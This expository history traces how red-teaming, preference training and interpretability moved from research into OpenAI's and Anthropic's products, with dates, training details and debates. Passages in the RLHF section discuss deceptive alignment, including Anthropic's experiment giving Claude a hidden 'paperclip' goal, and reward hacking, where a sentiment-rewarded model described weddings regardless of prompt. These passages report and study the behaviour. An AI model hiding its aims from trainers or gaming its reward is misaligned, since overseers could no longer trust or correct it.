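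OpenAI was the first of the two companies to red-team a product for public release. It had red-teamed DALL·E 2 and opened it to the public by July 2022, 27 months after the April 2020 recommendation. Anthropic's workers had started attacking models three months before OpenAI invited its testers, but those were research models. Anthropic chose not to release Claude in 2022 and had no public product until 2023, when it commissioned experts to test Claude 2 for national security risks. That test was one of six cases that Feffer and colleagues examined.

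The founders' departure therefore did not bring red-teaming to users any sooner. OpenAI lost two people who had worked on its release studies but kept others who could develop it.

### From a test to a condition of release

Anthropic went further in one respect, by publishing rules on what had to happen before it released a dangerous model. On 19 September 2023 it adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined AI Safety Levels, each with a level of dangerous capability and the protections required for it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level for which it could not provide the protections.

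AI Productivity, a website about software tools, lists red-teaming before deployment, real-time monitoring and a rapid response to problems as requirements of the third level, ASL-3. That level covered models that could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the site described the policy, Anthropic still placed every Claude model at the second level, so the ASL-3 requirements did not yet apply to any of them.

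By this measure, the written requirement came 32 months after January 2021. OpenAI's account describes regular testing at its launches, which also counts as production practice, but a published rule lets outsiders check whether the company has followed it. Other companies adopted similar frameworks, and GovAI credits them with shaping laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic later changed the rule. The rewritten third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and is organised around a published safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, some of which outside reviewers examine. Anthropic said in its announcement that more than two years of experience had shown the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits, and that it wanted to be more open about its decisions.

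The new version also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. These matter to any promise to pause, because a company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. In April, according to its list of updates, Anthropic let the independent trust that helps govern it request external review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which strengthened outside checks a little. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

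Developers now publish test results in a system card, a long document released with a model. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 begins with Anthropic's decision, made after testing, to release the model with one of the sets of safeguards in its policy. It also has sections on hacking skills and third-party assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 added harder tests of the safeguards. These cards are the company's own accounts, and they don't show what would have led it to decide otherwise.

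In 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, for defensive security work. A published summary of the model's card by hugobowne notes that the company restricted access because of these skills, not because its policy required it. For the first time, Anthropic also spent 24 hours checking whether the model behaved as intended before letting its own staff use it.

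In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared this with GPT-2, the only earlier model he could name whose developer at first withheld it from the public altogether. OpenAI had in fact released a small version of GPT-2 at once. He thought OpenAI had acted on a general worry in 2019, while Anthropic acted on a specific ability of its model. Earlier, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, he had agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3, but thought Anthropic's process for such decisions was "breaking down" and might fail for a stronger model.

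### The dispute over standards

Red-teaming spread faster than agreement about what it involved. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the hacking conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then, and the executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times.

Definitions of red-teaming also differ. Ganguli and colleagues include changing the model afterwards so that it no longer gives the harmful responses. The executive order's definition covers only finding the flaws. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* covers dangerous abilities and threats to infrastructure as well as harmful responses. Two companies could therefore both report red-teaming a model after doing quite different things.

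Feffer and colleagues compared six cases of red-teaming, including tests of GPT-4 and Claude 2 and attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers. Some developers ran one round of testing, and others used the results of each round to plan the next. Workers with little time tended to repeat the harms that were easiest to produce, so harder attacks might go untested. Developers published examples of harmful behaviour in only three cases, and a full set of attacks in only one, Anthropic's. They usually disclosed what crowdworkers earned but not what expert teams cost. The researchers accepted that red-teaming can be useful inside a company, but objected to officials and companies treating it as an answer to every risk, which they thought came close to "security theater", a show of protection that doesn't make anyone safer.

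*Security practices in AI development* (2025) notes that companies still have no common standard for what a red-team report should contain, and that testing after preference training cannot find every fault the training left. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that testers concentrate on faults in the model, whereas military and security red teams question the whole plan, including how people will use the system. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) takes up the still unresolved question of how to judge whether an attack succeeded, on which Anthropic's reviewers had disagreed four years earlier.

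Practitioners partly accept the criticism. Microsoft's red team wrote *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) in response to what it called a healthy dose of scepticism. The team attacks whole products, as a real intruder would, and its report offers a common way to describe threats, with case studies. Testing whole products addresses the complaint about testing models alone, but the scheme is Microsoft's own, and other companies don't have to adopt it.

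OpenAI replies that human testers are most useful where no reliable test exists yet, and that their findings can be used to build one. For the image generator in GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) turned thousands of conversations from testers into an automatic test that measures how often the system produces forbidden images and how often it refuses harmless requests. Anyone can repeat the test on each new version, which makes the results easier to compare. Anthropic's 2022 study is a reason for caution about such tests, because the prompted models looked much safer against fixed prompts than against people.

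## How preference training reached users at OpenAI and at Anthropic, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI's customers were using models trained on people's judgements before Anthropic had a product. OpenAI led by fourteen months counting any training on human ratings, or by four months counting only reinforcement learning against a preference model. Both companies used the same published method, so something else must explain the gap, such as the staff who stayed at OpenAI, its existing customers, its computing power, or Anthropic's decision to wait.

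### InstructGPT

The version of GPT-3 that OpenAI's customers used from June 2020 had little training beyond pretraining, so it continued their text instead of doing what they asked. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments.

Some of the people who had trained models to summarise Reddit posts set out to fix this. Paul Christiano, who ran that team, recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that some members began applying the summarising method once it seemed ready for production. Ryan Lowe came to lead the effort, which became a separate team.

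The result was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned in three steps. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful responses. In the first step, the contractors wrote good responses to some of a set of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those responses.

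In the second step, the contractors ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a preference model learned from the rankings. Ranking six responses gives 15 pairwise comparisons and takes far less reading than judging 15 separate pairs. But the comparisons overlap, because each response appears in five of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the preference model fitted its training data too closely after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for one prompt at once.

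The third step used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the earlier papers, to train the model on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The preference model had 6 billion weights regardless of the size of the model being trained, partly because training a preference model with 175 billion weights could be unstable.

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they wrote. The team took at most 200 prompts from any one user, removed personal information from the training prompts and left out data from businesses that had built the models into their own products. In the ranking data, about 46% of the prompts asked the model to write something, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas and only 4% asked for a summary.

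Customers seldom gave plain GPT-3 direct instructions, so the labellers wrote the first prompts themselves, basing some on what people on the waiting list had said they wanted to do.

Ouyang and colleagues also had to deal with an alignment tax. After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They reduced the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text, which changes what the training tries to maximise to

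J = average of [r − β × ln(π / ρ)] + γ × average of ln p(x)

The square bracket contains the reward that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019, made up of the preference model's score r and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which here is the model that had learned to imitate the contractors. In the added term, x is a passage of ordinary pretraining text, p(x) is the probability that the model in training gives it, and γ sets the term's weight. A model that forgets how to predict ordinary text loses reward. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that adding this term worked better than raising β.

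### What the human data bought

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of plain GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. Training on the contractors' work therefore improved responses to customers' requests more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

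OpenAI described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that customers found hard to bring out, since it used less than 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining. The result doesn't mean that the small model knew more. The comparison may also have been unfair to GPT-3, because the test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models, and GPT-3 needs a different kind of prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, the results hardly changed.

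OpenAI also checked whether the models had learned only the tastes of 40 contractors. Labellers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. In a separate experiment, preference models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by other labellers.

The safety results were mixed. On tasks where the response should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote much more of it than GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of bias. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the false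 premise and offered several theories.

Part of the reason is that Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, even if a request was harmful. They left the question of when a model should refuse to later work. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team by then, acknowledged to Fortune (2022) that a model so good at following instructions would be easy to misuse. Anthropic's team was collecting comparisons for harmlessness at about this time, so the two companies were already using the same method somewhat differently before either sold a chatbot.

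Twenty people wrote the InstructGPT paper. Four of them (Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Lowe and Christiano) had also written the Reddit summary paper, and of those four only Christiano had left OpenAI by the time the InstructGPT paper appeared. John Schulman, whose 2017 paper introduced PPO, and Sandhini Agarwal had also stayed. Leike had recently joined, and Amanda Askell was the only one of the twenty who had gone to Anthropic.

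Dario Amodei is not an author, but he had influenced the method much earlier. Christiano recalled that in 2017 he considered testing the idea with artificial feedback from a program, and that Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people from the start.

### What customers were actually using

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default language models on its API. It wrote that they had been in beta for more than a year and that this was the first time its alignment research had reached a product. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* reports that selected customers had tried them in 2021. API users could still choose the original GPT-3, but Leike told Fortune that the beta customers much preferred the new models.

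The announcement's footnotes qualify its suggestion that customers had been using models trained by reinforcement learning all along. OpenAI had deployed an early version in January 2021, as Anthropic was getting started, but according to Ouyang and colleagues, that version had learned only from responses written by labellers, not from comparisons between responses. The models that became the default a year later were trained on the same human data as the paper's models, but with a "similar but slightly different training method" that OpenAI promised to describe later.

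Outsiders mostly missed the footnote. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects its writer's earlier claim that RLHF had caused the odd habits of one of these models. The writer had repeated the claim to dozens of people over several months, and none of them had contradicted it. OpenAI then published an index of its models that cleared up most of the confusion. OpenAI had trained the January 2022 default and its successor, text-davinci-002, on human-written responses and on model responses that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It trained only the next version, text-davinci-003, with PPO against a preference model, and released it a few days before ChatGPT in November 2022.

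People's judgements therefore shaped the January 2022 models only by determining which responses they imitated. No preference model scored the models' output during training, so the method does not meet the definition of RLHF. The models may still have learned from RLHF indirectly, by imitating responses from models trained with it. Leike said a mix of earlier models had written the highly rated responses, but he did not say how OpenAI had trained those models.

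### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A Reuters report in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), based on unnamed people familiar with the events, attributes the timing in large part to rivalry with Anthropic. Some OpenAI employees were building what they called a "super-assistant", and Schulman was working separately on a chat interface. OpenAI had considered a launch in March 2023, alongside its next large model, GPT-4. In mid-November, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic had a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as fast as possible, which left them about two weeks.

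They could hardly have met that deadline without what OpenAI already had, which was a stronger language model than GPT-3, nearly two years of experience with labellers and customers' prompts, and a working reinforcement learning system. OpenAI used these to build ChatGPT, which let anybody hold a conversation with the model on a free web page. The bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023.

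### Claude, held back

In April 2022, Anthropic described an assistant trained on weekly human feedback, but nobody outside the company could yet use a product based on it. Reports differ on when the first Claude was ready. Reuters, citing a later statement by Anthropic, puts its training in early 2022. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, writes that the company had just finished training Claude in summer 2022. Its roughly 50 employees were in awe of what they had made.

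Amodei decided not to release it, and Anthropic kept testing it internally. He told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. NDTV reports that he gave the same reason on a podcast in February 2026, adding that a race might not have left enough time to build the systems safely. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, describes staff discussing the question on Slack. Some feared that other laboratories would rush out their own chatbots once the public had seen Claude, and would spend less time testing them.

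In 2024 Amodei said of the delay, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", though he added that it was "not totally clear-cut". The race had started anyway, and the delay had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic and dates from after ChatGPT's success, when having waited made the company look principled. Reuters' sources independently support some of it. If they are right, OpenAI had heard about Anthropic's chatbot by mid-November 2022, so Anthropic did not make Claude up afterwards. The sources do not confirm why Anthropic waited, and it may also have had a practical reason. When Claude came out, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that Anthropic had been investing "for several months" in the infrastructure to serve models to customers, according to beSpacific's *Anthropic launches Claude, a chatbot to rival OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. If Anthropic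 was still building this infrastructure in late 2022, it might have struggled to offer Claude widely that summer.

Before the release, Anthropic changed the training method it shared with OpenAI. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own responses according to a list of written principles, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of responses by the same principles, and developers train the preference model on its judgements of harmlessness instead of people's. In Anthropic's original experiments, people still judged helpfulness, and the reinforcement learning that followed was the usual kind. The method reduced the need for workers to provoke and read harmful responses, and it put the standard for harmlessness in a document that people could read and dispute. Amodei described Constitutional AI to Fortune (2023) as one of the big ideas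 behind Claude.

Outsiders first used Claude in late 2022, in a closed test with partners including the notes and documents app Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) announced a wider release on 14 March, when organisations could request access to Claude through a chat page and an API. The public got access with Claude 2 on 11 July.

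Six days before releasing Claude, Anthropic explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) why it was ending the delay. A reader's reply in *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* quotes the explanation that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had become smaller. ChatGPT had narrowed that gap. This suggests that Anthropic's rule was to avoid being the first to show the public a new level of ability, and OpenAI had already shown this one.

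### Dates and lags

The lags below run from January 2021 to the month of each event, so they could be off by a few weeks.

| Date | Company | What people outside the company could use | How people's judgements entered the training | Months from January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | OpenAI | Early InstructGPT, in beta | Responses written by labellers | 0 |
| January 2022 | OpenAI | InstructGPT, as the API's default | Written responses, plus model responses with top ratings | 12 |
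| November 2022 | OpenAI | text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT | RLHF | 22 |
| Late 2022 | Anthropic | Claude, in closed tests with partners | RLHF; Constitutional AI at some point before release | 21 to 23 |
| March 2023 | Anthropic | Claude, on request | RLHF and Constitutional AI | 26 |
| July 2023 | Anthropic | Claude 2, open to the public | RLHF and Constitutional AI | 30 |

OpenAI's first paper on the method came out in June 2017, 55 months before the January 2022 default, 65 before ChatGPT and 69 before Claude's release. By January 2021, 43 months had passed. Researchers needed most of that time to get from simulated robots to useful text, and Anthropic's founding group was at OpenAI for nearly all of it.

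The size of OpenAI's lead depends heavily on which row is used. OpenAI made a model trained on human ratings generally available to customers 14 months before Anthropic did. In RLHF proper, its lead was four months at most, and the two companies were practically level if a closed test with partners counts as production.

### Why OpenAI was earlier

The founders' departure did not interrupt preference training at OpenAI, because most of the people who had trained labellers for the summaries stayed, as the author lists of the earlier papers show, and the company soon hired Leike. OpenAI deployed its first instruction-following model in the same month that the founders were starting Anthropic, so OpenAI's staff must have begun the project before the split. Anthropic had to assemble a new team for preference training, but that team had a working assistant by April 2022, so the missing specialists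 cannot have delayed Anthropic by much more than a year.

OpenAI's customers probably gave it a bigger advantage. They supplied tens of thousands of realistic prompts, whereas Anthropic had to pay people to come up with them. OpenAI also had an API, billing, content filters and rules for reviewing applications, so it could put a better model into production by changing a default. Anthropic had to build a service and find its first users. Its founders had left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with how it handled that product, and by leaving they gave up the fastest way to bring their own method to users.

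Computing power only partly explains why ChatGPT reached the public before Claude. Preference training takes much less computing power than pretraining, and Anthropic had finished a 52-billion-weight model in 2021 and the first Claude by the summer of 2022. Computing power mattered more for serving the public. Millions of people used ChatGPT within weeks, and OpenAI had Microsoft's money and data centres to run it on. Anthropic's position was much weaker that autumn. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose head had led Anthropic's $580 million funding round in April, collapsed 19 days before ChatGPT's launch.

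Had Anthropic released Claude in the summer of 2022, its lag would have been 17 to 19 months. Claude would have reached the public several months before ChatGPT, but at least five months after InstructGPT became OpenAI's default in January 2022. Anthropic's deliberate delay can therefore explain why Claude came after ChatGPT, if the company could in fact have served it that summer. InstructGPT's earlier lead had more to do with the staff who stayed at OpenAI and the product they were working on.

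The two lags were also not independent. If OpenAI moved its chatbot's launch up from March 2023 because of rumours about Claude, then the founding of Anthropic brought RLHF to the public about four months sooner, through the company its founders had left, and holding Claude back did not have the effect Amodei wanted. The evidence is what unnamed people recalled more than three years later, and launch plans often change for several reasons at once.

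With only two companies to compare, nobody can separate these causes with much confidence. The dates do not show how quickly OpenAI would have moved if the founding group had stayed. Amodei might have put more people on preference training, or argued for keeping the results in the laboratory for longer. The dates also do not show how much of OpenAI's lead came from the founders' earlier work there. InstructGPT started from GPT-3, which came from a project that Amodei had led.

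### Did it help safety or sales?

People who worry about AI have argued for years over whether putting this method into products was a good idea. Christiano defended it in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch. He had an obvious interest because he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. By July 2023, Vox reported, he was also one of the first trustees of the body that helps govern Anthropic.

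His main argument was that researchers cannot make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has built the simple solution and watched it fail. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in what would go wrong with it. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need the same components as the simple solution. Engineers who had made one such method work would also be better at the next.

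The most common objection to RLHF is that it made AI more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that its commercial importance was small so far, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well. He thought others would certainly have developed RLHF as it became more important. He also made the overhang argument that avoiding RLHF would only have hidden how capable the models were until people noticed. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

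A critic who replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was astonished by this. The critic thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic also thought other laboratories would not have done the same soon, since Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had built its own RLHF system, and the critic did not count it because so many of its people came from OpenAI.

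That last point is true of Anthropic's leaders but less true of its preference-training team, few of whom had done such work at OpenAI. Anthropic is therefore some evidence that skilled newcomers could rebuild the method from papers in a little over a year. It is weak evidence about companies without leaders who had seen the method work and believed in it from the start.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded for other reasons. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, made it easy to try, and launched it after two years of progress that the public had not noticed. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have done about as well. Head-to-head comparisons of text-davinci-002, which learned by imitation, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, seemed to him to show a real but modest difference. Other readers disagreed, including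 one who had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better on the day it came out.

In February 2023 the critic proposed Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, as a test case. Sydney had behaved so badly that the critic considered it unfit to sell, and another commentator had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF. But this argument depends on a guess, and Sydney could have failed for many other reasons.

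OpenAI sold models tuned on people's ratings for ten months before ChatGPT without causing similar excitement, so human data alone was not enough. In November 2022, ChatGPT combined RLHF with a better underlying model, a chat window and free access, so the dates alone can't separate their effects. Ouyang and colleagues had measured the effect of RLHF separately and found that labellers preferred it to imitation, but those ratings don't measure how many customers or investors it attracted.

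The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than their tone suggested. The critic estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano probably accepted that, and guessed that without ChatGPT's release powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic thought the money would do disproportionate harm because much of it would go directly towards more capable systems.

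Another reader objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way has effects even if it was bound to happen, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits to judge whether the overall effect was negative.

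### Does it hide the problem?

Other critics worry less about sales than about RLHF removing behaviour that looks bad and leaving behaviour that only looks good, which could make developers overconfident. Christiano accepted that some things look fine but are bad, but he pointed out that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study them, or deliberately use a weak judge and check the results with a stronger one. He also doubted that anyone would search for a deeper solution just because the easy one was unavailable, since there were many other quick fixes to try.

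*Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes a model that OpenAI rewarded for positive sentiment. The model settled on wedding parties as the most positive subject and ended up describing one whatever the prompt. The compendium argues that a model trained only to predict text can continue a passage in many directions, while reinforcement learning makes it pursue a goal. Christiano doubted that this matters as much as people think, because training a model to imitate good responses produces most of the same changes.

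The most serious version of the worry is that a model might behave well in training because it has some other aim and is waiting for a chance to pursue it. Christiano thought the existing arguments could make this plausible but could not justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%, and that only experiments would settle the question. Anthropic was attempting one by July 2023. Vox's reporter watched Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, plan a version of Claude with a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to find out whether standard RLHF would remove the deception, and Kaplan warned him that it might simply do so. Anthropic was by then selling models trained with RLHF, and its researchers did not know which problems the method could fix.

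### Human feedback in later models

Both companies still listed human feedback among their methods in 2025. OpenAI's February system card for GPT-4.5 describes RLHF as a traditional method that the company combined with newer supervision techniques. Anthropic's May system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists human feedback alongside Constitutional AI and training in selected character traits. The InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's April 2022 paper had reported how many people judged responses and how much data they produced. The newer descriptions are too brief for outsiders to work out how much of a model's behaviour still comes from people choosing between responses.

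## Interpretability, from research team to release checks, 2020 to 2026

Preference training and red-teaming rely on a model's responses, so they can miss a model that behaves well only because it is being tested. Interpretability researchers hope to catch such a model by studying its internal computations. Chris Olah led this research at OpenAI and continued it at Anthropic, but it took longer than the founders' other methods to be used in a model release.

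### Circuits

Olah's team at OpenAI studied InceptionV1, a neural network that classifies photographs. Such a network consists of neurons, small units that each add up their inputs and fire, or pass on a positive number, if the total is high enough. The team spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and the connections between them, while most interpretability researchers looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compared the team's approach to early biologists' work with microscopes.

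The team made three claims. The first was that networks consist of features, which are properties of the input that a neuron or a combination of neurons detects. The second was that the weights link features into circuits that carry out algorithms a person can follow. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The team called the claims speculative, and noted that Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839 and the third was badly wrong.

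Their main example was a family of ten neurons that seem to detect curves, each at a different angle. Many researchers doubted that neurons had such clear meanings, and suspected that a supposed curve detector responded to some texture that often accompanies curves. In one test described in *Curve Detectors*, co-author Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of these neurons had responded to them. The images that made it fire strongly reliably showed curves at the right angle.

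Strong responses were rare, however, and many images that made the neuron fire weakly had no curve that Cammarata could see. When the team weighted the images by how strongly the neuron fired, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the total. The researchers thought the neuron was finding faint curves he had missed. This explanation is convenient, but their pictures of what had excited the neuron in each image support it. Drawings of curves gave firmer evidence, raising the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. The detector was accurate but fragile, since tiny changes to a drawing could change its response dramatically.

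In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then set a stricter test. They worked out from the weights how earlier line and edge neurons combine into a curve detector, and built a small network with hand-chosen weights. Its neurons responded to curves much as the originals did.

The team could also explain neurons that nobody had expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth colour on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

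Both of these articles appeared in late January 2021, after Olah had left. The project was unusually open, with free articles and a public chat channel of more than 600 people, so a determined outsider could have studied most of what Olah took to Anthropic.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things remained a problem. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks fit in more features by spreading them across many neurons, which they called superposition.

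### Starting again with language models

Language models are built differently from image models, so Olah's team at Anthropic could not simply apply the old methods to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the approach needed to be "significantly rethought".

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads and adds to this list. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons then process the result at each position. The team removed the neurons and studied models with at most two layers of attention heads, compared with 96 layers in GPT-3.

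The usual formulas combine which earlier tokens an attention head reads with what it copies from them. The researchers separated the two, and could then multiply the weights along each path through the model to see what that path contributed to the prediction. A model with no attention layers can predict the next token only from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, it can also use one earlier word to adjust its prediction. With two, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first.

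This explained the small models well but covered little of a standard transformer, because the team had removed the neurons, which hold about two thirds of its weights. They had tried to interpret those neurons and mostly failed. After publication, they found that a bug in their software had hidden some of the interaction between attention heads, and they published a corrected diagram.

Olah was the only one of the six OpenAI researchers who wrote *Zoom In* to be among this paper's 25 authors. He led the research with Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda. He had brought the aim, the standards of evidence and his own skill, and he discovered the most important circuit in the paper. The rest of his old team had not moved to Anthropic with him, although Shan Carter was there by 2023.

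The researchers also had to write their own tools, because a program for inspecting a small model on one computer does not work when the model is spread across several. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes software Anthropic wrote that lets a researcher read or change any number inside a model of any size while it runs. The software took only about 1,000 lines of code because it relied on the company's system for running large models. Two of the founders, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, helped Elhage with it, so their engineering skills benefited interpretability as well as training.

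### Induction heads

The circuit that Olah discovered consists of two attention heads. Suppose a text contains "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The first head adds to each token information about the one before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". At the second "cat", the other head, called the induction head, attends to "sat" because of that mark and makes it a more likely continuation. The same mechanism works for any pair of words, including random pairs that never appeared together in training.

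Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier ones because they have more context, an effect researchers call in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues measured it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by comparing a model's loss on the 50th token with its loss on the 500th. They trained and examined 34 models and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times to see what each one did. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed.

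For small models without ordinary neurons, the experiments show that these heads cause most of the improvement. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the two changes happen together, which could have another cause, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged. Later researchers outside Anthropic accepted that the heads exist. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues called the evidence for them robust in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), but noted how little anyone knew about their variety and how they emerge.

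The study also drew on the founders' experience with scaling language models. It measured in-context learning using a method from Kaplan and McCandlish's 2020 work on scaling laws, and it compared dozens of models, which required a group that could train them easily.

### Superposition

Attention heads had given way to analysis, but the neurons still had several meanings each. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested Olah's old suspicion on networks so small that the researchers knew the right answer in advance. They gave each network more features than it had room for, and trained it to compress them and then recover them:

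x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, W compresses it, Wᵀ expands it back, b is a constant for each feature, and ReLU changes any negative number to zero.

When the network had to store five features in two numbers and the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored all five as directions in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If one feature is present with a value of 1, the formula (before adding b) gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Setting b to −0.31 brings the neighbours to zero, ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and only the feature that was present remains.

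The method fails when two features that are not neighbours occur together. Each then gets only 0.19, while the absent feature between them gets 0.62, so the network recovers the wrong one. If features are rare, this seldom happens, and the extra capacity is worth the occasional error.

"Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that a neuron might respond to both cats and cars because the two seldom appear together. It does not prove that large models work the same way, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results would generalise.

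### Splitting neurons into features

If a network stores many features in few neurons, which is called superposition, researchers need a way to separate them. An alternative is to train a model without superposition. Anthropic tried this for some time and gave up, because training can favour neurons with several meanings even when nothing is superposed. Suppose one neuron, which is either on or off, has to help predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different correct answer. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

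Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, instead took an ordinary trained model and added a second network to interpret it. This sparse autoencoder rewrites the neurons' activations x as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of a feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. There are more features than neurons, so many different sums would fit. Training chooses among them by making this loss small:

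loss = (error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term penalises activity, which favours explanations that use few features. If λ is 0.05, a sum with a squared error of 0.10 and a total activity of 2 has a loss of 0.20. Another with a squared error of only 0.02 but a total activity of 9 has a loss of 0.47, so training pushes towards the simpler explanation.

The team applied this method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Most of its features had a meaning that a person could recognise. But the researchers had found no satisfactory measure of how well an autoencoder was working, so they relied partly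 on reading examples themselves.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported an independent version of the method a few weeks before Anthropic published its own, and Bricken and colleagues credited that work. The outside work had begun in response to Anthropic's 2022 study, which made the problem public and so let other researchers reach the same solution.

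*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the new tool to the image model from 2020 and found curve detectors that the original team had missed, because the network had spread them over neurons that seemed to have no clear meaning.

### Production models

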